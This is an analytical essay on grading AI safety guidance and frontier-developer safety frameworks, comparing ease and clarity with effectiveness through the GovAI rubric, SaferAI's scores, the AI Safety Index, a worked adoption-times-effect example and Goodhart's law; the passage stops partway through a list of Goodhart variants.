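# Judging AI safety guidance by whether developers find it actionable

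## What does it mean to call safety guidance actionable?

Safety guidance is any document on how an organisation can reduce a risk, such as a checklist, a technical standard, a code of practice or a company's own policy. The guidance discussed here is for companies that build the most capable AI models, and it concerns severe harms such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Union has a Code of Practice for these developers, California has a statute, and about a dozen developers have published their own policies, usually called AI safety frameworks. Outside groups have begun to grade these documents, some with published rubrics (fixed lists of criteria).

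A grader can judge guidance by how clear it is and how easily a developer could carry it out, or by how much risk it would remove if the developer did. Graders who rely mainly on clarity and ease might favour guidance that is easy to follow over guidance that reduces more risk.

One hypothetical instruction to an AI developer is, "Before every release, an executive must sign a form confirming that the company has considered safety." Any company could do this within days, but the model would be just as dangerous as before. Another is, "Do not release a model until outside biologists, with full access and several months to try, have failed to get help from it that would bring a novice closer to making a dangerous pathogen." This test could stop a dangerous release, but the company would have to find the biologists, decide what counts as help, and hold back a finished product while its rivals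 sell theirs. Developers would rate the form as easier to carry out, even though the test would rank higher on harm prevented.

Ranking safety guidance by how easy it is to act on can give the same order as ranking it by how well it protects people. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits are very clear rules, and Hopkins (2005), in *New Strategies for Safety Regulators*, cites evidence that police campaigns to enforce them significantly reduce road deaths. Any problem would therefore come from assuming that guidance protects people because it is easy to act on.

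### Four complaints in one phrase

A developer may call guidance "not actionable" because the wording is too vague to act on, the step is technically impossible, it costs too much, or the company doesn't want to do it. A demand that no user should ever be able to trick a model into giving harmful help is clear, but no developer knows how to guarantee it. The biologists' test is possible, but a small start-up may be unable to pay for it, and a large developer that could pay might still prefer not to wait.

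The dispute over the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, involved several of these complaints. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code brought "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and also overreached. Legal uncertainty is a complaint about clarity, whereas overreach is a reason for not wanting to comply at all. Google signed but warned of slower approvals and exposed trade secrets, which are business costs. Both companies were responding to the same text, so the wording alone cannot explain why only one signed. Feasibility also depends on who has to do the work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the most intensive requirements in an earlier draft were mostly feasible "for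 big companies" (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Each complaint needs a different remedy. A drafter can rewrite a vague sentence. An impossible step needs research or a substitute, and an unaffordable one needs more time or a lighter version for small firms. A company that is unwilling to act requires enforcement. A score of two out of five does not show which remedy is needed, and a drafter can often raise the score by weakening the safety measure.

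From here on, actionability means how clearly guidance states what to do and how feasible it is to do it, regardless of whether anyone is willing to. But when the people who would have to act give the rating, it measures perceived actionability, which reluctance can influence even if they answer honestly. These people work for the regulated party, meaning the organisation that the guidance addresses, whether or not the guidance has legal force.

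Effectiveness is a separate quantity. It is how much a measure reduces risk if the developer carries it out as intended. Some scholars of regulation, such as Coglianese and Lazer (2003) in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the word more broadly to mean a rule's impact on the social goal it serves, which depends on whether firms comply. The narrower sense treats compliance as a separate question. It is closer to the sense in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which asks whether a framework would keep risk acceptable "if adhered to".

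### Diver's three properties of a good rule

Administrative lawyers have long worked on a version of this problem. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Colin Diver (1983) distinguished three properties of rules. A rule is transparent when its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible when people can apply it to concrete situations without excessive difficulty or effort. It is congruent when it produces the behaviour that the policymaker wanted. The first two properties concern how easy a rule is to use, and only congruence concerns whether it achieves its goal.

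Diver uses the example of a policymaker who wants airline pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One draft rule bars anyone over sixty, as the US aviation regulator did in 1959. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third consists of tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Everyone understands the age limit and can apply it in seconds, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some continue who should not. The "unreasonable risk" draft seems close to the policymaker's aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they require a great deal of work. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't help much. An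 exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but irrelevant.

A strict ban on racial variables in AI models would be easy to understand, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a model can still learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes. They add that such blunt rules can even keep developers from finding and correcting the bias.

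Diver also suggested a way to measure the three properties, in which a sample of the rule's audience applies the rule to a set of hypothetical cases. The rate at which they agree with one another measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. Comparing their answers with the ones the rulemaker wanted measures congruence. Diver called these measures expensive proxies. They test how respondents apply the rule without asking for their opinions of it. The respondents' behaviour is enough to score transparency and accessibility, but congruence also requires an answer key from another source. A grader of AI guidance could already measure the first two by giving ten developers the same test results and asking whether the model has crossed a given danger threshold. The answer key would be much harder to get, because nobody has a tested list of which models, with which safeguards,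 would have led to a catastrophe.

Clarity still matters. Diver expected clear rules to win more voluntary compliance and cost less to enforce, and warned that a vague rule can seem to fit its purpose but fail because people misread it. Making a rule more precise, however, may only replace errors in applying it with errors in the rule itself. Diver would favour transparent rules where violations are easy to hide, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and flexible or intricate rules where misclassification does serious harm. Both conditions hold in frontier AI development, because much of it happens out of public view and a wrong decision about a dangerous model could be disastrous. Diver's scheme therefore doesn't justify a general policy of putting clarity either first or last.

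### From guidance to lower risk

Guidance lowers risk only if developers adopt the recommended measure and carry it out correctly, and the measure then works. If any of these conditions fails, the guidance reduces risk little or not at all. Guidance that nobody can follow therefore reduces no risk, however protective it looks, and this is the best reason for asking developers about it.

Developers' ratings of clarity and ease are most informative about adoption. They are also somewhat informative about execution, since engineers who cannot make sense of an instruction will probably carry it out badly, though people also misapply instructions that seemed clear to them. The ratings contain almost no information about whether the measure works. Developers may well know a good deal about that; Coglianese and Lazer say that one advantage of leaving choices to firms is that firms have the most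 information about their own risks and controls. But a grader has to ask developers directly whether a measure would have stopped a failure, as well as whether they could carry it out.

Research on major accidents has found cases where safety measures were in place but were the wrong ones. The patterns Hopkins lists include workers who had the wrong kind of protective equipment and people who followed the wrong procedures. An auditor who asked whether equipment was available and whether staff followed procedures would have answered yes to both questions.

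The safety scientists Drew Rae and David Provan use two terms to describe this gap. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019), "safety work" is activity within an organisation whose primary purpose is managing safety, such as risk assessments, inductions, safety meetings and injury statistics. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury itself. Whether the first leads to the second depends on the steps between them. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, uses the induction as an example. An induction is supposed to change what a worker knows, and so how the worker acts on site, and so how safe the site is. Provan also told the inspectors about a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

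Organisations do work of this kind to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep their management systems running. Regulators end up inspecting this safety work because it is so hard to see whether the underlying work is safe. Conditions on a site can be right one day and wrong the next, and some road crews move so often that their own managers have to phone the supervisor to find them. Evidence that safety work was done then replaces evidence that the underlying work is safe. The people who do safety work may also lose sight of its purpose. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks.

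In their 2019 paper, Rae and Provan offer a theoretical model. They do not measure how much safety work is wasted, and they do not call it worthless. Some of it prevents injuries, and an organisation that did none could not persuade anyone to let it operate. The distinction between safety work and the safety of work applies fairly directly to AI. Signed forms and published policies are safety work, while the safety of work includes whether a model is secure against theft and whether it actually refuses to help a would-be poisoner. Safety work is likely to do well on any scale of clarity and ease, because an instruction to produce a document is easy to write clearly and easy to complete.

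### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for keeping severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

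Alaga and colleagues describe four usual parts of a company's safety policy. In risk identification, the company works out how its models could lead to catastrophe and how much risk would be too much. Risk assessment covers the tests for dangerous capabilities and the criteria for interpreting the results. Risk mitigation matches safeguards to each level of capability, and usually includes "red lines" at which the company must stop developing or deploying the model. Risk governance is meant to keep the company to its own policy, and covers who oversees the company, who monitors compliance, and what outsiders get to know.

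Together, these parts form a set of if-then commitments. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy required the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model above its "High" threshold. Words like "significantly" and "sufficiently" serve the same purpose as "unreasonable" in Diver's pilot rule and have the same weakness.

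Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that thresholds often use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that most companies qualify even major decisions, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Demands for clearer frameworks are therefore reasonable, though a clear threshold could still be in the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities with their potential real-world impact.

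Frameworks are also unusual as guidance because developers write them for themselves. No universal standard defines acceptable risk, so each company sets its own. The law has begun to change this arrangement. Companies that sign the EU Code must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this requirement applied to roughly five to eight companies. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Developers subject to these fines have a good reason to care how feasible their own promises are.

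### Steps, processes and outcomes

Guidance also looks more or less actionable depending on the kind of rule it contains. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of an organisation's activity they regulate. Some rules prescribe the technology to use or the steps to take, and others set an outcome that the organisation must reach or avoid. A third kind, management-based rules, requires the organisation to plan by finding its own hazards, choosing its own controls and checking that they work.

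American meat inspection shows why a regulator might move from one kind of rule to another. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". The steps were simple but bad at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a management-based rule, which required each plant to chart its production process, find the points at which it could control a hazard, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach.

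Rules that prescribe steps are the clearest, but Hopkins notes that they lag behind technology and can encourage employers to satisfy the letter of a rule without thinking about the risk. A rule that sets an outcome can also be precise if the outcome is measurable, as with workplace noise. For the most capable AI models, the proposed outcomes tend to be broader. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on frontier AI regulation, gives as a possible principle that such systems "should be safe and secure". That principle fits the goal but is too broad for an engineer to work from.

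Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed prescriptions. SB 53 is largely a rule of this kind. Its instruction to write and publish a framework is clear, but a developer can follow it to the letter with a framework that protects no one. Hopkins found the same difficulty in workplace safety. Regulators can establish that a company has gone through a risk management process, but they need to know how well it did so, which has no yes-or-no answer. Companies under such broad duties also needed guidance on how to comply, and fairly prescriptive codes developed to provide it.

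## How much do existing graders of AI safety frameworks reward clarity and ease?

None of the published graders described below scores a framework by asking developers how actionable they found it, which would be the most worrying form of grading by ease. Outside experts or independent researchers assign the grades, and developers mostly just supply facts about their own practices. Alaga and colleagues object on principle to developers doing the grading, writing that companies should not "grade their own homework".

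Clarity and ease can still raise a grade indirectly. A rubric may include feasibility as a criterion or give more points for precise wording. Graders also depend heavily on what companies publish. Developers write the frameworks, so their sense of what is practical has shaped the text before any outsider reads it.

### The GovAI rubric

Early reviewers compared company policies with lists of good practice. One team used 42 practices proposed by the British government. In 2024 a paper by Titus for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposed nine criteria for a good framework, including clarity and robustness. Later that year Alaga and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published the first rubric that also had grades.

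The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators. Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern effectiveness. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. Graders look for a causal path from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk, empirical evidence of that path, and agreement among experts. Expert agreement counts for less because experts may be biased. Robustness is how well the framework handles uncertainty, through safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision.

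Three more criteria concern whether the company will do what it says. Feasibility is how hard the commitments are to meet. Compliance covers who is responsible for each task, what incentives staff have, and who checks on them. Empowerment is whether those staff have enough resources and enough independence from, for example, the product team. The remaining two criteria concern what outsiders can verify. Transparency is whether they can understand the commitments and the reasons for them. External scrutiny is whether third parties review the framework and audit how the company carries it out.

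If all seven criteria count equally, whether people can understand and carry out a framework counts for about as much as whether it would work. Feasibility and transparency make up two sevenths (29%) of the total, and so do credibility and robustness, the two criteria for effectiveness. Counting indicators gives a similar result, with six of the 21 for feasibility and transparency and seven for effectiveness.

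But two sevenths is a generous estimate of the weight given to ease and clarity. Only one of the three feasibility indicators concerns how difficult the commitments are. The other two are the company's competence and the resources it sets aside, which it can improve by hiring people instead of promising less. Transparency also includes the reasons behind each commitment, which help outsiders judge whether it would work. On the other hand, Alaga and colleagues also tell graders to consider, under robustness, whether extra margins and backups are worth their cost.

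The team includes feasibility because a company might rely on a commitment to control a risk and then discover that nobody can carry it out. For example, a framework might let the company train a more dangerous model on the promise of a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. Graders therefore check whether the necessary science exists or will exist in time, and whether anyone has done the same thing before. The team includes transparency for a similar reason, since outsiders can hardly tell whether a vague commitment would work.

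Still, a company can improve its feasibility grade by promising less. Alaga and colleagues say that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. That rule could earn a high grade for credibility but would get a terrible one for feasibility, since nobody yet knows how to do the verification.

The grade definitions partly guard against rewarding trivial promises. To earn an A, a framework has to satisfy the criterion fully and show effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes". A trivial promise is feasible but shows almost no effort, and graders have to decide for themselves whether feasibility or effort matters more.

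Alaga and colleagues also admit that the seven criteria are unlikely to matter equally. For example, they say a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy. If an A is worth five points and an F none, that framework would average 3.6, between a B and a C. They advise against a single overall grade partly for this reason, and suggest in a footnote that anyone who wants one could multiply the categories instead of averaging them. They expect some readers to average the grades in their heads anyway.

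The 2024 paper proposes three ways to apply its rubric. Independent experts, ideally more than 20, could grade frameworks in a survey. They could also revise their grades after a workshop, in a Delphi study. Or auditors with access to confidential documents could assign the grades. Developers would have the most influence over audits, since they might choose the auditors and their staff would give interviews. But the paper contains only made-up grades for five imaginary frameworks, so it doesn't show how experts would weigh feasibility against credibility when grading a real one.

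### SaferAI's 780 scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has applied a much more detailed rubric. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

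The researchers published a score from 0% to 100% for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, along with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score an imaginary company would get if it combined the best provision any of the 12 has written for each criterion.

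| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
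| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

The scores are low partly by design. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

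None of the 65 criteria gives credit for a commitment being easy to meet, but clarity affects almost every score. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the topic, 25% if the details are sparse, and 90% if they are comprehensive. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". Under the published weights, criteria that require a defined risk limit, a defined threshold, or a precise account of a method or safeguard make up roughly a quarter of the total. Criteria that require evidence that the safeguards are good enough make up only about 8%, or 13% including checks that safeguards keep working.

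Anthropic received the only perfect score among the 780, for stating how often it would test its models, measured both in time and in added computing power. No company scored above 25% on proof that measures against misuse meet their own targets.

SaferAI's scoring rewards clarity, but it often penalises wording that makes a framework easy to satisfy. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" can do almost anything and still keep its word, so that wording is easier to live with than "we will pause" at a stated threshold. A company could still score well with promises that are precise but undemanding.

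Graders focus on what a document contains partly because they want their grades to be actionable. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that companies can learn from their rubric's grades what to improve but not how. Stelling and colleagues responded by replacing broad qualities such as robustness with specific practices that a researcher can look for in the text. They expect a framework that scores highly on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too, but report no test of this.

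### What the peer ceiling measures

The peer ceiling of 51% is nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores could therefore reflect what companies choose to adopt rather than what is possible. They add that closing the gap could substantially improve safety, assuming better frameworks go with lower risk.

The ceiling is limited evidence of feasibility because it shows that some company was willing to publish each commitment, but not that the company carried it out. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

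G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% on the criterion for a management risk committee, and the next-highest company scores 25%. Without G42's score on this criterion, the governance ceiling would fall by about four points. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The ceiling also varies across the four groups, from 75% for governance to 28% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Risk analysis for frontier AI, however, may need methods that nobody has developed.

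Missing science is a plausible explanation for low scores on the parts of risk analysis that require measurement. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as the largest share of attacks that may get through, and it is hard to choose such a number without good data on how attacks lead to harm. But missing science doesn't explain everything in the group. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Stating a maximum probability requires a decision, not a scientific advance, although checking a model against it would be very difficult. Google DeepMind also had more specific thresholds in an earlier version of its framework, so missing science cannot be the only reason for vague ones.

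Another possible explanation is that governance commitments are easier to make. A company can satisfy many of the governance criteria by creating a role, naming a committee or describing a reporting channel. These activities are mostly what Rae and Provan call "safety work". To score well on risk analysis, the company has to state how much risk it will tolerate and show that its thresholds keep risk below that level. Outsiders could then hold it to those statements. The four groups of criteria have equal weight, so a new committee and a quantified risk limit both earn points towards the same total.

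However, the medians count against this explanation. If governance commitments were easy, more companies would have made them, yet the median score for governance is 20%, barely above the 17% for risk analysis. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero, even though an officer who can stop a launch is easy to describe in a document. Giving someone that power could be very costly to the business. We can't tell from the scores alone whether companies lack the methods or are reluctant to commit.

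### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI's method matters most when two companies' scores are close. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an outside audit and then choosing auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say they could not detect either failure without internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform.

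Existing graders also take each framework at face value, although companies do not always follow what they publish. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, despite committing in its framework to share test results.

Under this method, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta earned more for describing how its models could lead to disaster and for saying how it would look for new risks after release. It also got 75% for stating its risk tolerance in words, because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% on the same criterion because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. That difference is worth about 1.5 points of the total under the published weights, which is more than Meta's whole lead, so the ranking of the two companies depends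 on how clearly they wrote.

Meta's text is less strict in places. It commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched existing tools might not trigger the commitment. Google DeepMind also scored higher than Meta on treating risks, at 27% to 20%.

Other graders put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives it 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scope, since they read only the frameworks, while other graders also consider evidence such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. They see the assessments as complementary, which is reasonable, but because theirs covers only the frameworks, Meta's one-point lead is not evidence that its models are safer.

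### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers another comparison, because its graders used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and some of its evidence but decided the scores themselves. They gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. The comparison is imperfect because the index covers evidence up to June 2026, and several companies had revised their frameworks after SaferAI's assessment. SaferAI also updated its own ratings in July 2026.

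Frameworks are only one of the index's six domains, alongside risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Together the domains contain 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, divide up the domains and give each of nine companies a letter grade for every domain they cover. A company's overall grade is the average of its six domain grades. Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so an expert can treat one as decisive and almost ignore another.

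The companies contribute through a 35-question survey about their practices, which five of the nine answered this time. They can use it to correct or add to the public record, but they don't rate how actionable any guidance is.

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The top three all got their best grades for information sharing, from B- to B+, and their worst for existential safety, from D to D+. Information sharing includes some fairly easy steps, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice, reporting to the G7 and answering the institute's survey. Existential safety covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people. Each counts for a sixth of the overall grade.

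The lowest-ranked companies also benefited from easy steps. Those with no published framework got a little credit in that domain for having signed general safety commitments. One of the experts called these commitments "generic".

Other parts of the index are closer to measuring results. For risk assessment, the experts consider the tests a company has run, not those it has promised. They noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. For current harms, they look at safety benchmarks and documented incidents. The incidents lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark scores, and one expert said passing such benchmarks amounts to "basic functionality". These are real outcomes, but they mostly concern harms that have already happened, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. There is no comparable record for the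 catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent.

The experts can also mark a company down when its conduct does not match its documents. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts lowered the company's governance grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. SaferAI's method would not capture this, since it takes the published text at face value. Expert grading is less consistent, though, because different experts may weigh the same evidence differently, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

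Like SaferAI's researchers, the experts want clearer frameworks. The institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all make their thresholds measurable. No indicator gives a company credit for realistic commitments, and the experts still criticize clearly written plans that they consider too weak. One of them called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk of losing control of its systems "sensible but entirely inadequate".

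The index favours practices that are easy to observe more than those that are easy to carry out. The institute chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and it admits that this may undervalue things like safety culture. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute cannot assess it. Such spending could prevent a great deal of harm without improving a company's grade.

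*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a 2026 ranking that grades the models themselves by how much it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards.

### How the scores divide

The table below gives the GovAI rubric's criteria equal weight. It uses SaferAI's published weights and the AI Safety Index's equal weighting of its domains. For SaferAI, "effect" means evidence in the framework that its safeguards are good enough. For the index, it means the domain closest to measured results. The rest of each score covers areas such as oversight, staffing and research.

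| Rubric | Who grades | Share for ease or clarity | Share for effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titus's criteria | Nobody; criteria only | Clarity is one of nine criteria | Robustness is one of nine criteria |
| GovAI rubric (Alaga and colleagues) | Independent experts or auditors | 29%: feasibility and transparency | 29%: credibility and robustness |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | SaferAI's researchers | Ease: none. Clarity: about 25% directly, and some influence on almost every score | About 8%, or 13% with checks that safeguards keep working |
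| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Seven outside experts | Ease: no indicator. Clarity: 17% for information sharing, plus part of the frameworks domain | 17% for current harms |

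## How could grading by ease distort the guidance?

The argument for giving some credit for ease is that a safety measure reduces risk only if developers adopt it. Its expected benefit is the probability that a developer adopts it multiplied by the share of risk it removes once adopted.

Public health researchers use the same arithmetic. NCCMT's guide *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives* credits Abrams and colleagues (1996) with defining a programme's impact as its reach (the percentage of people who receive it) times its efficacy. RE-AIM, the evaluation method the guide describes, also scores adoption, implementation and maintenance, and multiplies all five scores. A programme that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each ends up with 0.33. RE-AIM's developers thought their field paid too little attention to adoption. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) explain in *RE-AIM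 Planning and Evaluation Framework* that most published studies had emphasised efficacy, so practitioners learned little about whether a programme would work in other settings. Multiplying the scores is still an assumption, and NCCMT notes that nobody knows exactly how they interact.

### A worked example

The table gives invented figures for five measures that a regulator might recommend to AI developers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

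| Measure | Probability of adoption | Risk removed if adopted | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | 0.98 | 2% | 1.96 points |
| Staff training | 0.95 | 4% | 3.8 points |
| Tests for known kinds of misuse | 0.85 | 15% | 12.75 points |
| Outside audit that can delay a release | 0.5 | 40% | 20 points |
| Protection of weights against theft by a state | 0.2 | 60% | 12 points |

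Suppose the regulator can recommend only two of these, and that their effects simply add. The two easiest, the policy and the training, together remove 5.8 points of risk. The two with the largest effects, the audit and the protection of weights, remove 32 points. The two with the highest product, the audit and the misuse tests, remove 32.75 points.

With these numbers, a regulator who ignores ease loses less than a point, while one who looks only at ease loses more than four fifths of the possible reduction. Ignoring ease would do more harm if only one developer in twenty would protect its weights that well. Choosing by effect alone would then yield 23 points, almost ten fewer than the best pair.

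The two easy measures, the policy and the training, would remove only six points even if every developer adopted both. Raising the audit's probability of adoption from 0.5 to 0.65 would increase the expected reduction by the same amount.

Adding the effects of two measures overstates the total when both guard against the same danger. If each measure instead removes its share of the remaining risk, the pair chosen by ease removes 5.7 points, the pair chosen by effect removes 29.6, and the pair chosen by product removes 30.2, so the order stays the same.

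More seriously, the developers who adopt a measure may not be the ones who need it most. Glasgow and colleagues describe a workplace wellness programme that was more likely to attract employees with higher incomes and more education. If half of developers accept an audit, but they are the careful half and create only a quarter of the risk, the audit removes 10 points of risk instead of 20.

Low adoption does not always justify asking for less. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, assuming a lump-sum penalty for any violation, argued that a regulator without the resources to enforce a standard fully should usually set a weaker one. In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones (1989) showed that this advice depends on how the penalty varies. A firm that will miss a strict standard anyway has no reason to improve if the fine is the same for every violation, but it does if the fine grows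 with the shortfall. Jones concluded that, given the penalties in then-recent US environmental laws, regulators should set stricter standards when enforcement was weak.

### Selecting by ease

Real graders rarely know the numbers in such a table. If they select measures by ease, the average effect of what they select depends on how ease and effect are correlated across the candidates. Put both on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and assume that they are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and any relation between them is a straight line. Then:

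mean effect of the selected measures = correlation × mean ease of the selected measures

Animal breeders face the same problem when they select animals for one trait and want to know what happens to another. A breeding table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* gives the top tenth of a population a mean of 1.755 standard deviations above the population average. If ease and effect have a correlation of 0.2, the easiest tenth of measures will average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in effect. If the correlation is −0.3, they will average 0.53 below it.

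A grader who could select directly on effect would get the full 1.755. In *A new coefficient* (1949), the psychologist Hubert Brogden used this comparison to interpret the correlation as a measure of how efficient a selection is, provided that the relation is linear and the two distributions have similar shapes. With a correlation of 0.2, selection therefore achieves a fifth of the possible gain.

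Selecting measures by ease need not be worse than choosing at random, even if ease and effectiveness are negatively correlated, because developers adopt easy measures more often. Suppose that measures, if adopted, remove 20% of the risk on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that adoption averages 0.6 but reaches 0.9 among the easiest tenth. With a correlation of −0.3, the easiest tenth would remove about 15% of the risk if adopted, for an expected reduction of about 13 points each. Measures picked at random would average between 11 and 12 points, and the tenth with the largest effects would average about 19. Grading by ease would therefore do slightly better than chance but miss much of the available protection. It does far worse with the five measures in the table because their correlation is almost exactly −1.

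The actual correlation between ease and effectiveness has to be measured, and it could plausibly be positive or negative. Some measures, such as seat belts, are both easy to adopt and effective. But drafters probably discard ideas that are both difficult and weak before anyone grades them, so the difficult measures that remain tend to be effective. This could produce a negative correlation among serious proposals even if ease and effectiveness were unrelated across all conceivable measures.

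The bias disappears if easier measures are always more effective, or if all the measures are equally effective, since they then differ only in adoption. It also disappears if the grader uses ease only to choose between measures that protect equally well. If ease and effect are uncorrelated, selecting by ease favours neither weak measures nor strong ones.

### Goodhart's law

The formula applies to a fixed list of measures. Once grades matter, drafters write new guidance with the grade in mind, and the old correlation may not hold. Breeding has a similar problem. In an example from a University of Washington (2021) genetics lecture, animals selected for being 10 units above average on one trait are also 5 units above average on another. Their offspring could be higher, lower or no different on the second trait, depending on the genetic correlation between the two.

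Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

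Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and each has a plausible counterpart in safety guidance:

- Regressional: the highest scores are partly due to whatever separates the score from the goal. The guidance that rates best for ease will include some that is easy because it asks for little.
- Extremal: a relation that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Making a vague instruction clearer may improve protection, but the easiest instruction of all may be to sign a form.
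- Causal: someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A drafter might add a template that saves developers time but leaves the safeguards as they were.
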